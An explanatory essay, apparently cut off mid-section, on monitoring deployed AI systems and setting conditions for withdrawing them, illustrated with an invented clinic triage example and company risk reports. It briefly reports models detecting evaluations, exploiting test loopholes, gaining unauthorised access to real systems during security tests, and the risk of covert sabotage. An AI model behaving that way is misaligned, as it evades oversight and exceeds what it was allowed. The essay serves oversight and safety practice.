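# Monitoring deployed AI systems and deciding when a deployment is no longer justified

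## What makes a deployment justified, and what can change that

Deploying an AI system means using it for real work or giving it to real users, as opposed to testing it. An organisation deploys a system because, on the evidence it has at the time, the system seems better than other ways of doing the work and does no harm that would rule it out. That judgement can become outdated, so the organisation monitors the system by measuring it after people have started to rely on it. The organisation then has to decide whether to keep the system, restrict it, go back to an earlier version or switch it off.

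In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They count everything after a system enters "at least partial working operation" as post-deployment, so a pilot in one clinic qualifies. They define monitoring as "any type of measurement", continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering.

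Their definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider matters such as economic trends. Read strictly, it also leaves out how well nurses, clerks or an older model would do the same work. An organisation could follow the definition, know its AI's error rate precisely, and still not know whether to keep the AI. The workshop participants saw part of this problem, since the gaps they reported included performance baselines and systematic ways to compare models.

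### Why testing before release does not settle it

Most tests before release take place in a controlled environment, and Rao and colleagues give several reasons why the results may not hold once the system is in use. An AI model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so a correct answer in a test does not guarantee a correct answer later. Users make requests that the tests did not cover, and the settings they work in keep changing. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose weights anyone can download, adds that frontier models exploit loopholes in evaluations.

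A medical study shows how much test cases can differ from real use. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran AI tools on 2,000 text messages from patients in three US states and compared the messages with 41 scenarios written by physicians. The patients, all on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, wrote at a lower reading level (grade 4.6 against 5.8). Colloquialisms appeared in 59.1% of their messages and 19.5% of the scenarios. Physicians found a hazard in 8.2% of the real messages, while 66% of the scenarios contained one. Forty-one scenarios is a small set, but a tool that does well when two-thirds of cases contain a hazard has not been tested on finding hazards that appear in only about one message in twelve.

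A better test set would close some of that gap but could not close all of it, because the conditions of next year's use do not exist yet. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI reached a similar view of medical products in 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that current rules mostly suit static products that a regulator can assess at a single point in time, whereas AI products may change quickly and perform differently across settings.

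### A positive margin and no broken limit

A deployment is justified when the system does better than the alternative and breaks no absolute limit. The alternative is whatever would happen without the system: people would do the work, or an earlier model, or a competitor's model, or nobody. The margin puts a number on the comparison:

M = (B_s − H_s) − (B_a − H_a)

B_s is the average benefit of one use of the system, and H_s is its expected harm per use. Each way a use can go wrong adds its probability times its severity to H_s. B_a and H_a are the same quantities for the alternative. If M is above zero, the system is the better choice.

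All four quantities need a common unit, and choosing it is often the most disputable part of the exercise. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risk at work, prefers to weigh costs and benefits in money and uses qualitative estimates where a valuation is impossible or impracticable.

In an invented example, a group of clinics receives 10,000 messages a day from patients, and an AI sorts them by urgency so that staff read the urgent ones first. The nurses who used to do the sorting missed 20 emergencies in every 100,000 messages, and the AI misses 10. If cost, speed and everything else are equal, and a missed emergency does the same average harm, h, whether the nurses or the AI missed it, then the benefits cancel and M is 20h/100,000 minus 10h/100,000, or 0.0001h per message. Over the 3.65 million messages of a year, that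 small difference means 365 missed emergencies instead of 730.

In Basu and colleagues' study of real triage, the most sensitive workflow that met their target sent flagged messages to clinicians for review. It flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages and still missed 5 hazards per 1,000. Their hazards need not all be emergencies, so these rates are not directly comparable with the invented ones. No tool or combination reached their benchmark for working without clinicians, which was to catch at least 80% of the hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of the harmless messages. Stronger models have since succeeded the language models in the study, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The benchmark is also a fixed standard, based on the trial of an automated eye-screening device, so a tool can fail it and still do better than the staff who sort messages today, or pass it and do worse.

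The margin is a difference in absolute numbers, which matters because "the AI halves the misses" would also be true if the misses had fallen from two in a million to one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point with the example that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The choice of alternative matters at least as much. A clinic that compared its AI with leaving messages unsorted, for example, would approve almost any system. AI developers often assess marginal risk, the increase in risk over some baseline, which counts the added harms but not the benefits. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list the possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They found that at least six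 of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise reports that developers have no common baseline.

Even an honest comparison can miss harm that builds up over successive versions, so the test has a second condition. Suppose each new version of the clinics' AI misses 5% more emergencies than the one before, but adds enough benefit to keep the margin positive. Every replacement passes the comparison, yet after ten of them the AI misses 63% more emergencies than it did at the start. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how it can happen across a whole industry. If the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each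 new model can look incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

An absolute limit, meaning a level or kind of harm that rules out deployment however bad the alternative is, keeps the standard from slipping. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has long used something close to this. HSE observed that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk, so its framework has a top region in which a risk is unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits". In 2025, HSE said it had no intention of changing the framework's principles.

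A serious objection to the limit is that patients will be worse off if it bars the AI and the nurses perform worse. HSE allows an activity in the top region to continue for "exceptional reasons", but a strictly absolute limit allows no exceptions. That is a good reason to set few absolute limits, and to keep them for harms that nobody should be free to trade against convenience or cost.

### Six ways a justification can end

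Most of the changes that can end a deployment's justification leave the AI system as it was, but sometimes the system itself changes. Many organisations build on a model that another company maintains, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models can change without notice and outside the owner's control. For example, the clinics' supplier might install a new version overnight that is better on average but worse at messages in Spanish. The clinics would then have test results only for the old version.

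A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case name the model version and setting for which it holds. It also recommends a fresh assessment after model updates, jumps in capability, wider use or new intelligence about threats.

Inputs and users also change, and the failure rate alone can then mislead. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages report a real emergency, so that the AI misses one in ten and the nurses missed one in five. A bad winter doubles the number of emergencies. The AI still misses one in ten, but its misses rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 messages, which looks like a system going wrong. The nurses' misses would have risen from 20 to 40, so the AI's margin over them has doubled, though it might still exceed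 an absolute limit on misses. One participant in the NIST workshops remarked that knowing who is actually using a system "changes the stakes". If the clinics open the service to parents writing about small children, for example, and the AI is poor at reading those messages while nurses are good at it, the margin shrinks or vanishes.

Safeguards can weaken, and people learn to get around them. Patients may discover that writing "chest pain" brings a reply within minutes. They mean no harm, but the urgent pile fills up and people having real heart attacks wait longer. A nurse who spot-checks the low-priority pile finds nothing for three months and starts to skim. The stakes are higher when misuse is deliberate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. If such a model remains open to jailbreaks (prompts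 that defeat its safety training), better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and fine-tuning (further training by others after release) can remove more of the protection.

A deployment can stop being justified when a better alternative appears, even if the deployed system has not changed. A clear example from medicine is terfenadine, sold as Seldane from 1985, the first prescription antihistamine to relieve hay fever without making people drowsy. After approval, reports arrived of serious and sometimes fatal heart rhythm disturbances in patients who had liver disease or took it with certain other drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer tried warnings, new labels and letters to doctors, which reduced dangerous prescriptions but did not end them. The FDA still held that the benefits outweighed the risks. In July 1996, it approved Allegra, which gave nearly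 all of the benefit, apparently without the heart risk, and by January 1997 it had concluded that terfenadine should leave the market.

The manufacturer, which also made the safer drug, Allegra, fought the decision. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Seldane Pulled for a Safer Allergy Drug* that the company agreed to withdraw Seldane only once the FDA had approved a second version of Allegra, so that it again had two products to sell. That was in December 1997, seventeen months after the FDA first approved Allegra.

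For the clinics, the new alternative might be a paper checklist. Suppose the nurses devise one and, in a trial, their misses fall from 20 to 8 per 100,000. At that rate, they would miss 292 emergencies a year. The AI still works as well as it did when the clinics bought it, but it misses 365. Keeping it would now mean about 73 more missed emergencies a year, and a dashboard that tracks only the AI would not show this.

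Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that US health systems are similarly dropping AI tools that patients ignored or that Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, had made redundant. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) also describes Epic's own AI as an alternative to taking on another vendor. These cases mostly concern value for money, but lost benefit reduces the margin just as harm does.

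New knowledge can show that the first assessment was wrong. Terfenadine was dangerous to the heart from the first prescription, but doctors learned this only after it was approved. The clinics might learn from hospital records that many patients whose emergencies the AI missed had gone straight to an emergency department without complaining to anyone, and that the AI's true rate of missed emergencies was 25 per 100,000 all along. The nurses' figure could also be wrong. If it came from one unusually bad month, the AI may never have missed fewer emergencies than the nurses did.

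Finally, the accepted standard can rise while every risk stays the same. HSE reviews its past decisions partly because new knowledge, better technology or a shift in public concern may mean that protection once considered good practice no longer is. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. The historic risk of death in such activities was low, and formal licensing was normally reserved for things like explosives and nuclear installations. But the public wanted licensing, and the regulations came into force in 1996. A health regulator might similarly decide that no triage service may miss more than 9 emergencies per 100,000 messages. The AI, which misses 10, would then be ruled out, even if nurses still missed 20.

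### Noticing in time

The clinics can only estimate the AI's true failure rate, by dividing the number of failures they observe by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures could have occurred. If they count 10 misses in 100,000 messages, or ten days' traffic, the estimate is 10 per 100,000. The true rate could be higher because chance affects the count, and a confidence bound gives a limit on how much higher it is likely to be. Here the upper 95% bound is about 17 per 100,000. If the true rate were above that, a count of 10 or fewer would occur less than one time in twenty. Ten days of counting is therefore enough to suggest that the AI misses less than nurses who miss 20 per 100,000, provided that the nurses' figure is reliable, but it is far too little to distinguish an AI that misses 10 from nurses who miss 8.

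Alarms also go off by chance. A tripwire is a condition set in advance that forces a stated response once the system meets it. A false alarm is a tripwire that goes off when nothing relevant has changed. (Basu and colleagues instead use "false alarm" for a harmless message that a tool flags as urgent.) If the clinics investigate every ten-day block with more than 15 misses, an AI whose true rate stays at 10 misses per block will trigger an investigation in about one block in twenty, or nearly twice a year.

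Detection delay is the time, or the number of uses, between a real change and the alarm. Suppose the AI's miss rate doubles to 20 per 100,000 and the tripwire fires twenty days later. In that time the AI has sorted 200,000 messages and missed about 20 more emergencies than it would have at the old rate. A higher threshold would mean fewer wasted investigations but a longer delay, so choosing one takes both statistics and a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. No threshold can remove the delay entirely, because a missed emergency enters the count only when somebody finds out about it.

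## Writing down the conditions under which the justification fails

"The AI sorts messages better than the nurses did" is a reason to deploy, but almost no evidence could overturn it as worded, because it doesn't specify how much worse the AI would have to become, or how much better the nurses, before the clinics changed their minds. The clinics can settle that in advance by writing each reason in a form that a measurement can contradict.

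Each reason becomes a claim on which the decision depends. Beside it, the clinics put an assumption that must hold if their evidence is to support the claim, and an indicator, which is a quantity they measure in operation that bears on the claim. A threshold fixes the value at which they stop relying on the claim. An owner has to act when that happens, and a review date makes somebody look again even if it never does. Part of the clinics' record might look like this:

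| | The AI | The nurses | The urgent pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The AI misses at most 15 emergencies per 100,000 messages | Nurses sorting the same messages would miss at least 15 per 100,000 | Nurses open every urgent message within 30 minutes |
| Assumption | The supplier still runs the version that the clinics tested | Nurses work as they did when the clinics measured them | The AI marks at most 600 messages a day as urgent |
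| Indicator | Misses that hospital records reveal; the version number | Misses in a small random share of messages that nurses still sort | Size of the pile; time until a nurse opens each message |
| Threshold | More than 15 per 100,000, or any new version | Fewer than 15 per 100,000 | More than 600 in a day, or any wait over 30 minutes |
| Owner | Head of clinical safety | Head of nursing | Duty manager |
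| Review date | 1 March | 1 March | 1 January |

The clinics measured 10 missed emergencies per 100,000 for the AI and 20 for the nurses, but neither figure is used as a threshold, because the decision depends only on the AI missing fewer emergencies than the nurses would. The clinics can set a single threshold between the two figures and reopen the decision if the AI's rate rises above it or the nurses' rate falls below it. As long as the true rates do neither, the AI is no worse than the nurses.

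Two separate thresholds would not guarantee that. If the nurses' threshold were 12, the AI's miss rate could rise to 14 and the nurses' could fall to 13 without anyone having to act. The clinics would then miss about 37 more emergencies a year than if they went back to the nurses.

Crossing a threshold triggers a review of the deployment, which may still continue. In the bad winter described earlier, the AI's misses rise to 20 per 100,000, so the claim about its miss rate fails. But the nurses would have missed 40, and a reviewer who compared the two rates would probably keep the AI. An absolute limit, which applies however many cases the nurses would have missed, needs a separate entry that doesn't mention them.

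The urgent pile is included because the margin calculation was based on the assumption that the AI and the nurses are equally fast. Suppose the AI marks 500 messages a day as urgent and the nurses can open 600 in time. A 20% rise in urgent messages would use up the nurses' spare capacity, even if the AI had missed no emergencies. The daily count would show the problem well before any harm appeared in hospital records.

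### Indicators tied to a safety case

Engineers of driverless cars call this kind of measure a safety performance indicator. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, its principal author, describes the indicator as a metric with a threshold, used to check whether a claim in the safety case is true. Suppose a safety case relies on the car always leaving a certain distance when it passes a pedestrian. A closer pass breaches the indicator even if the pedestrian never notices, because part of the safety argument has turned out to be false.

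Ordinary performance figures can miss a breach. The clinics' average reply time could improve all year while a few urgent messages waited for hours. After a breach, the engineers can change the car to make the claim true again, or change the argument so it no longer needs the claim. Changing the argument is sometimes right, but it is also an easy way to hide an awkward result, so they should record their reasons.

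*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses the term "validity boundaries" for the conditions under which a safety case no longer holds. The reviewers want these boundaries to include capability thresholds, and note that operators in aviation, rail and nuclear energy maintain a safety case for as long as the system runs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also treats the safety case as a living document and recommends that developers identify the conditions that would require an update.

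Keeping such a document current by hand is slow. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to automate part of the work. Their system combines safety performance indicators with arguments that software can check for consistency. It traces a new test result or a breached threshold to the claims it affects, but people still have to judge whether the argument holds. The paper demonstrates the system on a template for a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

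Lee and colleagues have since designed a wider set of tools. The builder updates the safety case with each design or testing iteration, the validator lets government bodies or accredited third parties check it, and the registry stores the approved versions. Because design and testing trigger the updates, the clinics' safety case would be updated for a new version of the AI, but somebody would have to enter the information that the nurses had devised a better checklist.

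### The EU code and OpenAI's framework

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, includes a similar exercise. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

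That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company must put in a Model Report before it places a model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. The company sends the report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models.

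Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples are:

- One of the listed conditions has come true.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed or will change materially, or it has gained access to new tools.
- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems.
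- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the original tests, or make much better tests possible.

A near miss at one company can therefore require a competitor to reopen its own case. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before the changed version goes on the market. But none of the examples matches the nurses' column in the clinics' table. The code covers whether a model's risks are acceptable, so a safer alternative becoming available is not in itself a ground for reopening the case.

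Companies must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The exception for unchanged models is a weak point because most of the ways a justification can fail don't involve a change to the system. A company must still reopen the case if it notices a change in how people use the model, but the exception removes the six-monthly update that would have made it check for one.

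The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, adopts the duty in Measure 7.2 almost word for word. The company says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which they may stop being acceptable. The framework is looser than the code on updates. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report every six months, whereas the code requires an updated report unless an exception applies. The framework's examples of grounds for an update include a serious incident, but not near misses, flaws in the tests or the listed conditions coming true. These are only examples, and OpenAI has signed the code, so the omissions do not release it from the code's fuller list, but staff who worked from the framework alone could overlook a near miss.

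The code is more exact than the framework or the clinics' table about who should monitor risk. Under Measure 8.1, a company can meet its duty to allocate responsibility partly by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Samwald and colleagues assign ownership of the risk to the executives in charge of those activities. The clinics could copy this by letting the manager who bought the AI organise the response to a failed claim, while somebody else produces the figures. The head of nursing also has an interest in the nurses looking good, so an outsider should check that column.

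### The conditions that Anthropic published

A company can fulfil Measure 7.2 without publishing its conditions, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some. In its pilot report on sabotage by AI models, Anthropic argued that the report's conclusions would also cover future models within a specified scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

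Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 went further. In a two-column table, Anthropic set out the claims on which its argument depended and, beside each, examples of circumstances that could undermine it. Several were specific enough for someone to check:

| What the argument relied on | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards outside the model can cope with its ability to do covert harm | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage |
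| Many forms of monitoring give people a view of the model's behaviour | In a risky setting, fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what the model does |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, or gains equivalent to five times the computing power |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence that a government using Claude relies on any language model in this way |

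The condition about governments could come true without any change to Claude. The table gives no owners or review dates, and a listed circumstance would only "potentially" undermine a claim, pending further investigation. One listed circumstance was the wide deployment of a newly fine-tuned model. Anthropic expected this to apply to nearly all new models, so in practice each release would need at least a partial new audit.

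Such a release came two months later. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which had improved on its predecessor by more than earlier models had on theirs. Anthropic therefore gave less weight to the argument that a new model would probably behave like the previous ones. It wrote a new assessment, as the February table implied it should, but replaced the table with a paragraph. There, Anthropic said that many findings could make the assessment inapplicable to a near-future model and that it would probably redo the analysis for training runs that "could plausibly change" its conclusion.

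An outsider can check whether a model scored above 60% on a test, but not whether Anthropic should have found a change plausible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) criticises AI companies for not making standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. The February table is a partial exception, but the April paragraph is a good example of what she criticises.

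### When a risk is low because the model is limited

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", as the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from severe hidden misalignment.

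METR staff reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the safeguards or to alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

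Anthropic and the reviewers agree on the rating, but the reasons matter for what to watch. Serious harm of this kind requires a model that is capable of it, that attempts it and that gets past the safeguards. A simple way to write the risk is

R = a × p × s

where a is the probability that the model is capable of the harm, p the probability that a capable model attempts it, and s the probability that the attempt gets past the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two assessors both put R at 1 in 10,000. One trusts the training and the safeguards, and puts a at 1 in 10, p at 1 in 100 and s at 1 in 10. The other puts p and s at 1 in 2 each, and relies on a being only 1 in 2,500. Then a new model arrives that is certainly capable. If p and s stay the same, the first assessor's estimate rises to 1 in 1,000 and the other's to 1 in 4.

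If the METR reviewers are right, growth in capability is the condition to watch, because little besides limited capability would keep the risk low. Anthropic partly agrees. Its August report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly as models get larger. In April, Anthropic had called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but still judged it riskier than its predecessors because it was more capable. The company concluded that maintaining its safeguards would not keep the risk low and that it had to improve them faster.

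The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much weight the evidence on alignment and safeguards deserves today. Anthropic's comments on a draft of the review led METR to clarify some wording and improve a method, but not to change its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. The review is better evidence of gaps in Anthropic's argument than of how the models would behave if they were more capable.

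Capability is also becoming difficult to use as an indicator. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR estimate that the length of task AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple between six-monthly reviews. The paper also reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research have saturated, meaning that the models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

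An indicator can thus stop working just as the threshold comes near. METR had more access to Anthropic's private data than the October reviewers had. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

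A sensible precaution is to count the loss of a working measurement as a failed condition. OpenAI reports that it has similarly treated some models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. If the hospitals stopped sharing their records, the clinics could likewise count the AI's claim as failed until they found another way to count misses.

### Conditions that nobody foresaw

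A list of conditions can include only those that someone thought of. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody deeply understands the range of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, but argued that the routes to catastrophe it had examined, and others like them, account for the vast majority of the risk. That may be true, but it does little to protect against a route unlike any of them.

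One partial remedy is to write conditions about outcomes as well as causes. When terfenadine went on sale, a list of foreseen causes might well have omitted its interactions with other drugs. A condition about unexplained deaths among patients could have been written without knowing the cause. The clinics' count of missed emergencies also rises whether the reason is a software update or a new slang word for chest pain. But people have to be harmed before the count rises, so outcomes are a poor guide to rare catastrophes.

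An expiry date takes effect even if nobody has noticed a problem. When an approval expires, the system stops unless somebody makes the case for it again, whereas the system keeps running if people miss a review date. The six-monthly update in Measure 7.6 is closer to a review date, because the measure does not take a model off the market when its report is late.

However, an expiry date can take months to end a failing deployment. If the AI's miss rate rose from 10 to 25 per 100,000 the day after a six-month approval began, and no other check caught the change, the clinics would miss about 274 additional emergencies before the approval expired. Shorter approvals would reduce that number, but they would take more staff time, and people who have to renew an approval every few weeks can easily start signing without reviewing the evidence.

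A general duty to reopen the case covers the time in between. The grounds listed in Measure 7.6 are only examples, so a company must act on any reasonable ground, foreseen or not. But the company decides what counts as reasonable, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It also has to know that something is wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, one of the company's automated safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. It is easy to foresee that a safeguard might stop covering what it should, but Anthropic did not notice this gap for most of a year.

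The duty is stronger if people other than the owner can invoke it. The clinics could let any nurse, doctor or patient ask to reopen the decision, and require the head of clinical safety to reply in writing within five working days, with reasons if the answer is no. Most requests would probably change nothing, but a nurse who has just read a message that the AI should have marked as urgent may know something that the written conditions don't cover.

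## Recording what the system does and finding its failures

The clinics have set a written limit of 15 missed emergencies per 100,000 messages for the AI. To check this, they have to record what the AI does, choose which messages to examine, judge whether the AI was wrong, and get the result to somebody who can act on it. A failure can go uncounted at any of these steps. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so evidence from actual use carries more weight.

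Rao and colleagues used their workshops and literature review to divide monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies them to the clinics:

| Category | Question | Example from the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Emergencies missed per 100,000 messages |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Minutes a month when the AI is unavailable |
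| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often nurses move a message to the other pile |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Messages worded to trick the AI into marking them urgent |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Whether staff delete old records on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people who prefer to telephone now wait longer |

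Human factors came up more often in the workshop discussions than in the literature, while security came up more often in the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems work together. Their workshop findings come from discussion notes that two reviewers sorted by theme, so they show what experts worry about, not how often monitoring fails.

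One of those worries was the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The clinics' servers record the AI's speed and availability automatically, but someone has to look for missed emergencies.

### What to record

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes a basic design in which software captures a model's inputs and predictions and calculates metrics from them. The clinics need to record somewhat more. For each message, they should keep the text, the AI's decision, the exact version of the AI, the time a nurse opened the message and what the nurse did. They also need a patient identifier to match the message to a hospital record weeks later. Without the version number, they might see misses rise and never connect the rise to an overnight update.

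Participants in the NIST workshops said that logging is difficult when the parts of a system run in different places. The clinics would face a similar problem if the supplier held the records of the AI's outputs, the clinics held those of the nurses' actions and the hospitals held those of the outcomes.

Operators of an AI agent, which can use tools and act by itself, need a record of everything it was able to reach. Without one, they can miss incidents, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a case. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. But it had overlooked a set of transcripts,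 and a fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. The tests were supposed to run offline, so a record of their intended settings would have been wrong, but a log of actual network traffic could have identified the right transcripts from the start. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could search them in August for something it had not been looking for in January.

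Keeping every record is harder to defend when the records are patients' messages. Clio, a tool that Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, lets analysts learn from private conversations without reading them. A language model summarises the conversations, software groups similar ones, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues also used automated classification in their 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, and reported only aggregate results.

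Rao and colleagues note that the Clio researchers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. Clio also cannot establish a user's intent with certainty, and patterns among one system's users may not hold for another's. A similar tool could show the clinics that parents had started writing about small children, but it would not help them find one missed heart attack among thousands of messages about indigestion. The clinics need identifiable records to find that case, and strict rules about who can open them.

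### Choosing which messages to check

A random sample is the simplest choice. Every message has the same chance of selection, so the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the true rate. But if the AI misses 10 per 100,000 messages, a nurse who reviews 1,000 of them will find no misses about nine times in ten. If the AI missed 20 per 100,000, as the nurses did, the reviewer would still find none about eight times in ten. Finding no misses in a sample of that size is therefore almost no evidence that the AI misses fewer than the nurses did.

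The clinics can find more misses by reviewing more of the messages where misses are likely. Suppose that 2,000 of every 100,000 messages are in the low-priority pile and mention the chest, breathing, bleeding or fainting, and that these include 8 of the 10 misses. Nurses read all 2,000, plus a random 1% of the other 98,000. Each miss in the 1% sample counts as 100 in the estimated total, because each of the 98,000 messages had a 1 in 100 chance of being selected.

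This method is right on average, but its estimates vary widely. In 98% of ten-day periods, the nurses find neither of the two remaining misses and the estimate is 8. In nearly all the others, they find one and the estimate is 108. The clinics should keep the random part, even though the nurses have to read 980 messages for it and rarely find a miss, because the keyword list contains only the words that somebody thought of.

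Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, suggest another approach, checking the cases where the model is least certain, because models often perform worst there. This can find problems with fewer checks, but it would miss a message that the AI had confidently put in the wrong pile.

### Deciding whether the AI was wrong

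Hospital records are the most direct evidence of a missed emergency, but they arrive late and leave out patients who never went to hospital. Dolin and colleagues point out that true outcomes are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Researchers therefore use substitutes such as billing codes, laboratory results or earlier outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. The clinics could count visits to an emergency department within two days of a message. This would give them a figure sooner, but it would include some visits unrelated to the message and miss some emergencies that appeared after the two days.

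A nurse can review a message the same afternoon, but sees only what the AI saw and may also mistake a heart attack for indigestion if the patient described it that way. Reviewers should not know how the AI sorted a message, because knowing may make them more likely to agree with the AI's choice.

Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor way to estimate how often the system fails. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Patients may also not know that an AI sorted their message. If complaints double, the AI may have become worse, or the clinics may have moved the complaints button to a more visible place.

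Outside researchers have less reason to protect the system's reputation, but what they can find depends on the access they get. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Workshop participants also complained that outside evaluations are often one-off. Outside scrutiny can still help indirectly. Anthropic discovered its overlooked transcripts while assembling material to share with METR.

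Automated classifiers and AI judges (language models instructed to assess another system's output) can check every message within seconds. They are likely to miss kinds of failure that their training or instructions do not cover, and a judge may make the same errors as the system it assesses. They also flag messages that contain no failure, and when failures are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the correct flags.

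### When most of the flags are false

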